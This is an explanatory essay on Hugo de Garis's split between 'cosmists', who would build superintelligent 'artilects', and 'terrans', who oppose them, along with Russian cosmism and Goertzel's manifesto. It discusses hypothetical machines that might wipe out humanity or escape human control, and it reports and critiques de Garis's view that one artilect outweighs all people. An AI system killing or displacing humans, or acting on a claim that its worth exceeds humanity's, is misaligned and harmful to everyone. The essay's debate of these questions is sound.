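# Cosmists and terrans: the dispute over building superintelligent machines, and its likeness to religion

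## Where the words cosmist and terran come from

Cosmists and terrans are the two sides in a dispute over whether people should build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. Cosmists want to build the machines, even at the risk that the machines wipe out humanity, while terrans want them never to be built. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, named the two sides in a 1989 paper, and for the next two decades he warned that the disagreement would end in a world war. He also thought building the machines would be something like a religion to those who wanted it, and he counted himself among them. Few people use his labels now. Those who argue about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, have other names for each other but still disagree about whether to build it.

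### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947. He took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, avoided conscription for the Vietnam War with a psychiatrist's letter, and sailed for England. In *The Artilect War* (2001), a book manuscript, he wrote that he tutored mathematics in Cambridge, worked in the computer industry in Brussels, grew bored, and returned to university there at forty for a doctorate in AI. He then spent eight years in Japan, mostly at a research laboratory in Kyoto, before working at a laboratory in Brussels and at Utah State University. By 2008 he was directing a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University in China, on a four-year budget of 3 million yuan. He retired in 2010, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*.

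Wherever he went, de Garis worked on what he called an artificial brain. It was made of neural networks, which are circuits, or programs imitating circuits, of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and fires if the sum is high enough. He bred his networks with a genetic algorithm, a simulated form of natural selection. He generated a hundred random strings of bits, each of which set the strength of every connection in one network, and tested each network on a task such as making a pair of stick legs walk. He kept the strings whose networks made the legs walk furthest, copied them with small random changes, swapped segments between pairs of them, and repeated the process hundreds of times. The networks in his doctoral work had sixteen neurons. In 1992 he thought of running the process inside chips that a string of bits could rewire. The resulting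 CAM-Brain Machine could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and hold 64,000 modules for people to join together.

In 1993 de Garis announced that he would build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 his machine could handle 75 million, and its modules had not yet been joined into a brain. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in his profile *Hugo de Garis* from about that time, admired the hardware but saw its main limit as the need for a user to specify exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs. Much of what minds learn, such as how to get on with other minds, does not come in that form. De Garis told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away".

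Nothing in de Garis's laboratory was dangerous, and his fear was older than his machine. He was already writing about the fear in May 1989, when he had barely begun to evolve networks of sixteen neurons. He was alarmed by where the method led. An evolved circuit can work without anyone designing or understanding it, and de Garis called the craft "a black art" with no theory to guide it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he imagined a machine clever enough to run such experiments on itself and keep the changes that work. Its "moral circuits" might change too, and people would lack the intellect to see what the change meant for them. He granted that engineers would also build intelligent machines that stay obedient, but those did not worry him. He compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about life in a nuclear age when they first heard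 that the uranium atom had split.

### From "Terras" to terrans

The word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", has been in print since June 1989, when *AI Magazine* published de Garis's *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989). The article's abstract includes the question "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" and a plea for a world conference on the "artilect debate". It mentions rival scenarios but does not name any camps.

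De Garis already calls the supporters "Cosmists" in the paper he wrote that May and published the following year in a philosophy journal, the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. He calls the opponents "Terras" or "Terrestrialists", and uses "Terran" only once, as an adjective, in a remark about "Terran politicians". By August 1997 "Terran" had become the noun. That month the cryptographer Hal Finney used both words in their later form in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), a summary of an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. Finney found the terminology "rather confusing".

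De Garis also changed his explanation of the names. In 1990 he named the cosmists after the place where the artilects would probably go. With a trillion trillion other stars to choose from, he thought, the machines would hardly stay on "this provincial little planet". The Terras wanted to remain dominant on Earth. By 2001 he used the names to describe how each group sees things. Cosmists take a cosmic view, in which one species on one small planet counts for little, while terrans look inward to the Earth.

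In the same manuscript, de Garis introduced himself as the coiner of "artilect", "cosmist", "terran" and "gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions. His claim to "cosmist" needs qualifying, because the back cover of Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto* traces "cosmism" to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, and others around 1900. Historians call their movement Russian cosmism, and it looked forward to spreading through space and overcoming death. De Garis took his word from "cosmos", and neither his 1990 paper nor his 2008 one mentions the Russians. The most important difference here is that the Russians hoped people would stop dying, while a cosmist in de Garis's sense accepts that humanity may die out.

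De Garis had campaigned with words of his own coinage before. In the 1980s he toured the European media as a "masculist", or men's liberationist, with a vocabulary he had invented, and by his own count made more than 150 appearances. He wrote that he had learned from this period that he could push a new ideology to the media, and cosmism was the next one. When he pressed the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", Singer replied by email that he could not tell where de Garis's views fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

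In February 2001 de Garis put the question to readers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website in an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), whose title became his slogan. His 2001 manuscript was published as a book in 2005, and a Chinese version appeared in 2007, according to the interview page *Hugo de Garis* on Norman Nason's website. *The Artilect War* (2008), a conference paper with the same title as the book, summarized the whole scheme for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. The 1990 paper has only two camps. The 2001 manuscript briefly mentions a third, the "cyborgs", and the 2008 paper gives them their own section.

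### The question of species dominance

De Garis used the term "species dominance" for the issue that divides the camps, which is whether humans or machines should be the most powerful beings on Earth. From the start, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, he compared the dispute to the one between capitalists and communists. The later texts explain that the question of who should own capital once concerned only a few political writers, but two incompatible answers to it led to rival blocs and a cold war. De Garis expected the question of species dominance to move from academic debate to world politics in the same way, and to divide people more bitterly because the survival of the species would be at stake.

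The comparison fairly describes how an intellectual quarrel can come to organise politics, but it describes the choice at issue less well. Ownership of capital comes in degrees, and most countries settled on some mixture of public and private, whereas de Garis insisted that the decision whether to build artilects "has a binary answer". If he was wrong about that, the likeness to the Cold War is weaker.

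In his 2008 account, cosmists favour building artilects and terrans oppose it. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial components to their brains.

### The arithmetic of the artilect

An artilect in his sense is much more than a machine somewhat cleverer than a person. De Garis wrote of minds "trillions of trillions" of times above the human level, and he had a calculation behind the phrase. It begins with an estimate of how much signalling goes on in a brain, which de Garis gives as follows:

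10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second

To estimate the machine's computing power, he extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to the point where one atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the object makes 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches per second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. That is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's 10¹⁶. For a computer the size of an asteroid he gives 10⁵² bits per second, which is 10³⁶ times the brain's figure. The 2008 paper uses both factors, one in a section heading and the other in the text beneath it, but they are for machines of different sizes.

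The asteroid-sized computer depends on logic gates that don't erase information. Rolf Landauer found in the 1960s that computers give off heat when they erase information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it erases something nearly every time it operates. By de Garis's account, a solid block of atom-sized gates of that kind would get so hot that it exploded. Reversible gates have as many outputs as inputs and erase nothing, so a computer made of them could in principle be a solid block of any size.

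No one-bit-per-atom memory had reached the market by the end of 2020, and the totals vary widely with the method of counting. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis based his estimate on storage. He assumed that an asteroid contains 10⁴⁰ atoms, that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, and that simulating each neuron takes a trillion bits. That makes 10²² bits per brain and room for 10¹⁸ brains. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and multiplying by that factor makes the asteroid equivalent to 10²⁴ brains, a trillion times fewer than the 2008 paper implies. He added that even his largest numbers were far too small, because an artilect would be a quantum computer and a register of N quantum bits could do 2ᴺ calculations at once. Physicists expect gains on that scale only for certain kinds of problem. When he wrote, the best quantum computers had about seven quantum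 bits.

A deeper objection is that switching speed does not measure intelligence. A block of atoms flipping at random would score as high as an intelligent machine switching at the same rate. Colleagues had accused de Garis of assuming that computing power was enough, and in 2008 he conceded that the top supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits per second but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He also said he was open to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that a conscious, intelligent machine needs something beyond massive computation.

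He replies that a pregnant woman's body turns molecules from food into a creature that thinks, so matter can be assembled into something intelligent, and science can learn how by copying nature closely. Neuroscientists could not yet explain how brain circuits work because their tools were too coarse, but molecule-sized robots would let them look. Engineers would build each discovery into artificial brains. Eventually an "intelligence theory" would explain why Einstein's brain outdid most others, and engineers could plot intelligence against the features that go with it, such as connections per neuron in certain regions, and extrapolate.

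The first part of this argument is strong, because human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Penrose's doubt, if correct, would only mean that the copy must be more faithful. The last part is a guess. No existing mind shows that intelligence can be raised by a factor of 10²⁴, or that the phrase means anything, and human brains give little reason to extrapolate that far. He has also been wrong about the route so far, since the language models of the 2020s came from training networks on enormous quantities of text, with no molecular robots and little help from brain science. But his worry can still hold with a much smaller factor. By his own calculation, a machine with merely human intelligence that ran a million times faster would finish a four-year doctorate in thirty seconds.

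### Publicly terran, privately cosmist

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing between them. Friends called him a hypocrite for expecting all of humanity to take a side when he hadn't, and he eventually chose. In 2001 he wrote, in a book for the general public, "Privately I'm Cosmist" and "publicly I'm Terran". He wanted artilects to exist, and said that the prospect of building something godlike filled him with "religious awe". But he also believed that people should have the chance to stop the cosmists before the work went too far, and that somebody from inside the field had to tell them. He pointed out that a complete cosmist would have kept quiet and carried on with the work.

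His sympathy with the terrans had a personal source. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. His wife, then five, survived because someone handed her to a stranger on a railway platform in Brussels. He wrote that he would be proud to die as the "father of the artificial brain" but horrified to be remembered as the "father of gigadeath".

Goertzel thought de Garis's contradiction was worse than that of Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had also warned against AI while working in high technology. Joy's projects were only indirectly related to the things he feared, whereas de Garis was building brains and saying that brain building might destroy the world. De Garis told Goertzel, "I feel I am part of the problem."

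He defended carrying on by arguing that near-human AI would take decades and that robots would meanwhile relieve people of dull and dangerous work. He thought it was too early to stop, though not too early to begin the debate. This defence holds only if the warning signs come slowly enough for people to decide whether to stop, and he allowed that machines might pass from smart to far smarter "very quickly". He thought he had thirty or forty years left and did not expect to see true artilects in that time, which he described as a source of great frustration and disappointment.

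## What makes someone a cosmist or a terran

De Garis could be a cosmist in private and a terran in public because each term combines several beliefs, and a person can hold some without the others. The first is a forecast about whether anyone can build an artilect and how likely it would be to kill everyone. The second is a value judgement about whether a universe with artilects and no people would be acceptable. The third is a choice about whether to build artilects.

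None of these determines the others. Two people may both put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still disagree about whether to build the machines, because one cares more about the machines than the other does. People who care only about human welfare may disagree just as sharply if one expects the machines to cure diseases and the other expects them to kill people.

In de Garis's 2001 manuscript, cosmists and terrans share roughly the same forecast. Both accept that engineers can build artilects before the twenty-second century and that nobody can know beforehand how the machines will treat people. The machines might respect us as their parents, or they might think as little of us as we do of a mosquito, which people swat even though it contains billions of cells and no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. The two camps disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

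He defined both camps solely by whether they favor building superintelligent machines. In his glossary, terrans want to ban only artilects "beyond a certain intelligence level", so a terran can own a household robot.

Yet he also wrote as if the camps differed in their values, as their names suggest. He said terrans see human beings as "the ultimate concern of the human species", and he admitted choosing names that favour the cosmists because "there is power in labels". Since a definition based only on what people would choose to build doesn't establish what they care about, he needed an argument connecting the two.

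### From building to accepting extinction

The argument in the 2001 manuscript has three steps:

1. A cosmist is in favour of building artilects.
2. Artilects, once they exist, may decide to wipe out humanity.
3. Therefore a cosmist is prepared to accept the risk that humanity dies out.

De Garis also made a stronger claim, that cosmists put creating artilects ahead of the safety of the human species. In his essay for Kurzweil's website, he presented the third step as what building means "to the Terrans", but in the manuscript he asserted it himself.

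The third step fails for anyone who doesn't believe the second. A child who picks up a loaded gun, thinking it is a toy, puts everyone in the room at risk but hasn't accepted that risk. Similarly, someone who thinks artilects would be harmless can favour building them and still put humanity first. De Garis could answer that if the danger is real, optimists impose it on everyone, whatever they believe. That is a good reason for terrans to stop optimists, but it doesn't show what optimists value.

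The stronger claim fails even for people who know there is some risk. A parent who drives a child to school accepts a small chance of a fatal crash and does not value the trip above the child's life. A little algebra shows how much depends on the size of the chance. Count the result of not building as zero. Suppose that building brings a gain G if humanity survives and a loss L if the artilects wipe it out, and that the probability of the second outcome is p. On average, building does better than not building when

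(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently p < G ÷ (G + L)

Someone who thinks extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the gain would be good should build if p, the chance of extinction, is below 1 in 1,001. For someone who thinks it a million times as bad, the limit is 1 in 1,000,001. The gain could be entirely benefits to people, such as cured diseases. Both people put human survival far ahead of anything the machines offer, and both would build if they thought the danger small enough. A person's willingness to build therefore doesn't show how much they care about humanity unless their forecast is also known.

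De Garis's camps are at opposite ends of this scale. His terrans accept no risk at all, and they argue that the only way to keep it at zero is never to build artilects. They behave as if L were infinite. His cosmists think that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. The world had about six billion people when he wrote, so by that measure a single artilect is worth more than a hundred trillion times as much as humanity. Swapping humanity for an artilect would then be a gain, so a cosmist who reasons this way would accept even certain extinction. A definition by choice puts him in the same camp as the person whose limit is 1 in 1,000,001.

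De Garis made a similar argument against the terrans. He wrote that deciding not to build artilects means deciding not to build gods, so cosmists will regard terrans as "deicidal monsters", just as terrans will regard cosmists as killers of their own species. In both cases he treated a consequence of the choice as the attitude behind it. Terrans can decide against building artilects without wishing to kill gods, just as a couple can decide against having another child without wishing anyone dead.

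De Garis's inference does work when everyone agrees that the danger is large. If p is one half, for example, building is worth it only when the gain is greater than the loss, so anyone who goes ahead must value human survival less than what artilects promise. De Garis was imagining that kind of situation, because he expected the public to argue about artilects for decades while robots grew steadily cleverer, until nobody could claim to be unaware of the danger.

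The inference fails when forecasts differ, and so does the question de Garis used to sort his lecture audiences. In his 2008 wording, he asked whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe us out. The question doesn't specify how large the risk is, so one listener could assume a chance of one in a billion and another could assume even odds. Both could answer yes, and he would count both as cosmists.

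### Sorting people by what they value most

Goertzel later defined the two groups differently in a book on the Singularity, the point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer keep up. Terrans "consider the good of humanity as the ultimate value", while cosmists care more about "the flourishing of intelligence and life and complexity throughout the universe" than about humanity as one particular species. Giulio Prisco, a futurist writer, quoted and adopted these definitions in Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* (2025). He and Goertzel both call themselves cosmists.

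By this test, the optimist who builds artilects to cure diseases is a terran, which fits their motives much better. A cosmist also doesn't need to hope that people die out. Prisco took the definitions from *The Consciousness Explosion*, in which Goertzel and Montes (2024) hoped that humans might "still flourish greatly in their own ways" once machines had overtaken them. A person can rank intelligence in general above humanity and never have to act on the ranking, as long as the two don't conflict.

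The definitions leave some people out. Someone who thinks only happiness matters, in whatever creature feels it, does not treat the good of humanity as the ultimate value, but has no special interest in intelligence or complexity either. A religious believer may put God above all of these. People's values also do not determine what they will do. Someone who loves intelligence wherever it occurs might build artilects at once, wait a century, or campaign against the only kind anyone knows how to make.

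Prisco came to the labels while asking whether people should still want to send human astronauts to the stars or leave the stars to AI. Some readers had reacted angrily to his proposal that machines could go instead. He thought "cosmist" and "terran", de Garis's names for the two sides, were still the best, but he rejected de Garis's assumption that the survival of the human race is at stake. He argued that AI systems will be our "mind children", so the human race will survive through them whatever happens. He compared the fear of being replaced to his own fear, at about five, that growing up would mean dying and giving way to somebody else, when in fact he became a different person and is still himself.

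The comparison works for someone who gradually becomes a machine and remembers having been human, but not for someone whom a machine kills. The five-year-old Prisco lived on in the adult, whereas a person killed by an artilect does not live on in it, even if people call it a descendant. Prisco can call artilects part of the human race, but terrans are worried about the people now in it and their biological children, and a wider definition doesn't make them safer. Prisco himself hopes for a gentler future than his argument requires, in which most artilects leave for the stars and ordinary humans keep the solar system, with a kind of embassy there for anyone who wants to follow.

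### Five hard cases

The two ways of sorting people produce the same result for a terran who loves humanity and wants no artilects, and for a cosmist who would sacrifice humanity for them. Their results differ for people between these extremes.

| Person | Sorted by choice | Sorted by ultimate value |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher building a superintelligence meant to obey people | Cosmist | Terran |
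| Someone who builds only because a rival will | Cosmist | Usually terran |
| A supporter of a pause until someone shows that building is safe | Terran for now | Either |
| Someone who would welcome worthy machines but expects bad ones | Terran | Cosmist |
| De Garis himself | Cosmist | Cosmist, with misgivings |

The safety researcher wants people to stay in charge, and so do de Garis's terrans, who in his glossary want human beings to remain the dominant species. But she is trying to build an artilect, and de Garis would call her a cosmist because he thinks her plan will fail. He wrote in 2001 that he very much doubted that machines well beyond human intelligence would stay friendly to people, and he has not changed his mind. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, which summarizes an interview he gave in 2026, reports his doubt that humanity can guarantee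 long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. So he and the researcher disagree about an engineering question that evidence could in principle settle. Describing their disagreement as a clash between people who love humanity and people who don't would help neither of them.

A builder driven by fear of a rival would prefer that nobody built an artilect, but she would rather build one first than let the rival build one alone. She would sign a ban if she trusted the other side to keep it. In 2008, de Garis predicted that cosmism would be "an entrenched philosophy" in the American and Chinese defence ministries, simply because neither could risk falling behind. But fear of falling behind is not a philosophy about artilects, and it can motivate people who care only about their own country. This builder would be a terran by de Garis's lecture question, which asks what humanity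 should do, because she thinks humanity should not build artilects, even though she thinks she must build one herself.

De Garis partly noticed the problem with defining cosmists and terrans by whether they choose to build artilects. In the 2001 manuscript, he imagined weapons laboratories screening young scientists for cosmist opinions, which would be pointless if everyone who built such weapons were already a cosmist. He also imagined "fifth column" terrans working on the weapons. A terran who builds artilects is a contradiction under that definition, so in that passage he must have been thinking of what people believe or value. He coined the phrase "creeping cosmism" for the way nearly every institution wants slightly smarter computers to solve one problem or another. This could produce artilects even if very few people were cosmists.

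A supporter of a pause is hard to classify because she may change camps over time. De Garis's strict terran accepts no risk at all. The supporter of a pause would accept a small risk, perhaps one chance in a million, and wants nobody to build artilects until the danger is below that limit. If someone showed that it was, she would move from the terran camp to the cosmist camp without changing her values. She might put humanity first, or she might want artilects very much and fear that a hasty attempt would ruin the chance of good ones.

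De Garis conceded that he had described the split in "very stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect", and that most people are partly cosmist and partly terran. He still insisted that humanity must at some point answer yes or no to building superintelligent machines. But a ban could be more or less strict. Someone would have to set the "certain intelligence level" above which it applied, and governments would have to agree on when it began and what proof of safety would end it. His own position was to keep building now and be ready to decide later.

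A person might oppose building superintelligent machines for reasons that have little to do with humanity. She would gladly hand the future to minds that were conscious, curious and kind, but she expects machines that feel nothing and fill the galaxy with something pointless. Later writers call the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir "successionism". She holds that belief about some machines that people could build, but not about the ones she thinks they will build. De Garis's scheme has no obvious place for her, because he generally assumed that a vastly intelligent machine would be magnificent. He asked what artilects might create to match Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and answered that human beings are "too dumb to know". But if people can't know what artilects would create, they can't be confident that it would be worth having.

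De Garis continued his brain-building work and thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built artilects, which makes him a cosmist on both tests. He also had strong misgivings, and described a recurring nightmare, vivid enough to wake him in a sweat, in which artilects kill his descendants about a century in the future. But the terran half of his self-description doesn't fit his own definition, because in public he asked for a debate and a choice, and someone who wants artilects built could ask for the same.

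Whether someone would build artilects predicts which side they would be on if governments tried to enforce a ban, since the ban would apply whatever their motives. For most other purposes, this distinction is too coarse. The safety researcher might stop if she came to think that obedience was impossible, and the builder with a rival might stop if the rival did. Neither reason would sway a person who thinks one artilect is worth more than all of humanity. De Garis's arguments are mostly about that person, so "cosmist" is best used to mean someone who would build artilects while believing that they may well wipe people out.

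### The Russian cosmists and the defeat of death

Cosmism also has an older meaning that doesn't involve artilects. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's one common task was to abolish death, for the dead as well as the living. He said people should stop fighting each other, use science to control nature, and resurrect everyone who had ever died by gathering the scattered particles of their bodies. People would have to settle other planets to make room for the resurrected generations. Fedorov published little, and his followers printed his main work, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, after his death.

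As a teenager in the 1870s, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky educated himself in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. In 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. According to *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010), he wanted to leave Earth because he believed that settling space would perfect the human race and bring it immortality and a carefree life. He also believed in an "animated atom", the idea that all matter has some capacity for feeling, which philosophers call panpsychism.

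De Garis's hopes are on the same scale, and he shares the wish to leave Earth and the belief that science can defeat death. His starting point was similar too. In the 2001 manuscript, he wrote that he had begun to read about the biology of ageing because his friends were dying, and his second wife had died about a year earlier. He argued that because bacteria and cancer cells can divide without limit, death is a program in our molecules that scientists could rewrite, probably within a century.

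Hugo de Garis's reasoning then diverged from the Russians'. If he could make himself immortal, he thought, he might as well make himself more intelligent too. An increase of 10 percent might let him enjoy string theory, and he saw no reason to stop there, or even at a million or trillions of times. But if he became an artilect the size of an asteroid, his original self would be a negligible fraction of the whole. He therefore saw no point in going through the stages in between, and concluded that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

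The argument is sound only for enormous and rapid changes. If becoming an artilect would destroy the person who tried it, nobody gains personal immortality that way. But the modest improvements at the start of his reasoning would leave him the same person, living longer and understanding more physics, and he gave no reason why everyone who wanted those would have to go on to become an artilect. Fedorov would have objected to the conclusion on other grounds. He disliked the ordinary idea of progress because it means each generation pushes aside the one before, and he thought that children owed their dead parents a return to life. De Garis's cosmists would build an artilect knowing that this child might kill its human parents.

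### Goertzel's manifesto and its ten convictions

Goertzel began his *Cosmist Manifesto* as a series of blog posts in 2009. He chose the word "cosmism" for lack of a better one. He thought "transhumanism", the usual name for the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds, put too much emphasis on humanity. By cosmism he meant a practical philosophy of "enthusiastically and thoroughly exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos". He recommended joy, growth and freedom for all beings, and treated every belief as open to revision. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later made this modern cosmism the C in TESCREAL, their acronym for seven linked ideologies.

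Neither building artilects nor risking extinction is part of that definition. Machines come in with the Ten Cosmist Convictions, which Goertzel adapted from a list that Prisco had written for a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers. They predict that:

1. humans will merge with technology, though some will remain human with many more options than they have now;
2. people will create sentient AI and learn to copy their own minds into computers, which will let them live indefinitely;
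3. they will spread to the stars and merge with other species they meet there;
4. they will build virtual worlds in which conscious beings can live;
5. they will learn to engineer space and time;
6. science will keep most of the promises of religion, and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future";
7. intelligent life will come to steer the evolution of the cosmos;
8. scarcity will shrink until there is plenty for every mind that wants it;
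9. new ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom;
10. all these changes will improve the experience of humans and of their successors.

Prisco explained that "will" here expresses an intention, not an inevitability. De Garis tends to conflate the two. In his 2008 paper, he wrote that building artilects "will be inevitable, because we will choose to do it".

De Garis shares several of the convictions. He expects machines to become sentient and leave Earth, and he speculated that some super-artilect might be running our universe as an experiment. He imagined artilects travelling through wormholes in space-time and building with quarks. He also predicted that the whole world, including Africa, would become rich this century, and that a global state he called "Globa" would end major wars.

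De Garis agrees only in part with the prediction about copying minds. The 2001 manuscript describes how engineers might scan a brain, record the position and connections of every neuron, and run the result in a computer. He was interested in this mainly as a way to learn how brains work, because researchers could make as many copies as they liked and experiment on them. He asked whether switching off a copy would be murder, but he did not offer copying as a way for people to escape death. His case for building artilects also doesn't include resurrecting the dead, which is the idea that most directly connects Goertzel's list to Fedorov.

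They differ most over the last conviction. In the manifesto, humans and their successors both benefit, and those who choose to stay human lose nothing. De Garis expects billions of people to die in a war over whether to build the successors, and thinks the successors may kill the rest. When an interviewer asked about the manifesto, he said that he and Goertzel had essentially the same vision but differed over politics, because he could not believe the artilects would arrive peacefully. Goertzel likewise thought everyone who had used the word "cosmism" was pushing in the same general direction.

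Goertzel's cosmism differs from de Garis's more than that suggests. Goertzel's further principles include compassion for other sentient beings, and he advised against battles with the "enemies" of cosmism, whom he preferred to regard as part of "us". When a dilemma seems insoluble, he recommended changing the technology or the point of view until it no longer arises. De Garis thinks nobody can remove his dilemma in this way, and his cosmists would go ahead at humanity's expense. Someone could agree with all ten convictions and still answer no to de Garis's lecture question, because a machine likely to wipe people out would break the tenth. In 2010 Goertzel didn't need to say whether humanity or intelligence mattered more, since he expected both to flourish, but his later definitions of cosmist and terran depend on the answer.

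## The case for building superintelligent machines

De Garis wrote in the 2001 manuscript that the arguments for building artilects have to be "overwhelmingly powerful" because the survival of the species is at stake. The ordinary benefits of clever machines don't meet that standard, because terrans could get those benefits from robots that fall well short of artilects. A cosmist has to explain why anyone should build machines more advanced than those robots.

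His manuscript lists six arguments. Two concern the awe that draws people to the project: that cosmism could be a religion for scientists, and that building artilects would be building gods. The other four appeal to the size of the universe, human curiosity, profit and military rivalry. Elsewhere he adds a story about bacteria and an estimate of what an artilect is worth. Other writers have argued that the machines would be our children.

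### The size of the universe

De Garis thought his "big picture" argument was his best. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, there are billions of galaxies, and a human life lasts about eighty years in a universe billions of years old. On that scale, he argued, people are "of zero significance", so it would hardly matter if artilects wiped them out. An artilect could live for billions of years, leave Earth and discover how the universe works. He guessed that the argument would appeal most to intelligent people, partly because so many of the travellers he used to meet in youth hostels were graduates, but he said he might be wrong.

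The argument is weak where it infers that something is unimportant because it is small. Size matters when it brings something else people care about, as when a larger harvest feeds more people. But nobody thinks a tall man's death is worse than a short man's, and a toothache would hurt just as much if astronomers found that the universe was a thousand times larger than they had believed. If smallness made things worthless, artilects would be worthless too. An artilect the size of an asteroid a hundred kilometres across would be about sixty thousand times as wide as a person is tall, but the galaxy is about ten thousand trillion times as wide as the asteroid.

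De Garis also wrote that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity died out. Presumably it wouldn't, but it also wouldn't care if nobody ever built an artilect, a prospect he called a "cosmic tragedy". The journalist Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, similarly objects that present-day enthusiasts for replacing humanity treat people as expendable, yet also give them an essential part in cosmic history as the stepping stone to something better.

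A cosmist can reply that what matters is how much good the universe will contain, not size, and that people die too soon and stay too close to home to add much. This is a better argument, but it needs a reason to think artilects would fill the universe with anything good. It also depends on whether other civilisations exist. De Garis thought it "almost certain" that countless others had already built artilects, which people are too stupid to notice. In that case, one more would make little difference to the cosmos. If he was wrong and Earth has the only thinking creatures, everything that anyone has ever valued is on one small planet, which is a reason to be careful with it.

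### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis liked to explain why he was a cosmist at heart with a story in which an extraterrestrial with godlike technology visits Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled. It alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none of their descendants can ever evolve into many-celled creatures. There will be no plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy and expects the answer to be yes, even though the many-celled creatures that did evolve went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers. He says that people are now in the bacteria's position, and that a terran who bans artilects is doing what the visitor did.

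But it is hard to say who is worse off. A Beethoven who never exists doesn't miss anything, and the bacteria do better than they otherwise would. Some philosophers hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and by that rule the visitor has done no harm. Suppose, though, that the visitor could foresee that every many-celled creature on Earth would be in agony from birth to death. It would then have an excellent reason to stop them from evolving, even though none of them would ever exist to benefit. Anyone who accepts that possible misery is a reason against bringing creatures into existence needs to explain why possible happiness isn't a reason in favor.

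Terrans have their own reason to be wary of the rule. Many people who fear extinction think it would be worse than eight billion deaths, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Like the artilects, those generations don't exist yet. A terran who minds losing them accepts that a loss to nobody can still be a loss, and so can't dismiss de Garis's artilects just because they don't exist yet. Terrans could instead base their case only on people who are already alive, and it would still be strong.

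The comparison between bacteria and people is much weaker. As far as anyone knows, a bacterium feels and wants nothing, which is why readers side so easily with Beethoven. The story is harder to judge if the visitor comes to a planet of people with children and music, where a brilliant new species is about to evolve and kill them all. Few readers would call it a tragedy if the visitor stepped in, and those who did would have to weigh that tragedy against the killing of everyone already living there.

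De Garis answers that an artilect would be as far above us as we are above bacteria. But a creature's capacity to suffer doesn't depend on how far another creature surpasses it. A man with a broken leg is in just as much pain after a genius is born as he was before. Somewhere between bacteria and people, evolution produced creatures that could suffer, and people will still be able to suffer however clever machines become.

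The bacteria also survived. They live in the soil, the sea and the human gut, and a human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. Many-celled life ate some bacteria and hosted others. Terrans would have much less to fear if they expected artilects to treat humanity that way, but de Garis needs the story to excuse an extinction, which it can't do because the bacteria didn't die out.

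Finally, the visitor's interference is permanent, whereas a government can lift a ban on artilects. A moratorium is more like delaying the evolution of many-celled life by a few centuries out of three billion years.

### A trillion trillion people per machine

The bacteria story suggests that a more intelligent creature is worth more, and the cosmists value one artilect at a trillion trillion (10²⁴) people. In his essay for Kurzweil's website, de Garis, speaking for himself, raised the figure to a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶). He ranked human extinction as a smaller tragedy than the failure to build artilects, though he admitted that this sounded monstrous.

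To see how much depends on the number, imagine a gamble worse than any he proposed. An attempt to build an artilect is certain to kill all eight billion people, and it has only some chance, q, of leaving an artilect behind. If an artilect is worth V human lives, and worth of this kind simply adds up, the attempt is a good bet when

q × V > 8 × 10⁹

If V is 10²⁴, q must be greater than 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁴. That is roughly the chance of winning a ten-million-to-one lottery twice in a row. Other values of V give very different thresholds.

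| Worth of one artilect in human lives | Chance of success at which the gamble breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | None is high enough |
| 8 billion | Certainty |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 125 |
| A trillion trillion | 1 in 125 trillion |
| A trillion trillion trillion | 1 in 125 trillion trillion |

Someone who accepts either of the last two rows hardly needs to ask how dangerous artilects are. The argument depends entirely on the value premise, and de Garis gave no separate argument for it. His figures for an artilect's worth roughly match his figures for how much faster than a brain it could process information. But if speed measured worth, the best supercomputers of 2008, which by his own estimate came close to the brain's processing rate, would each have been worth nearly as much as a person, and scrapping one would have been close to murder.

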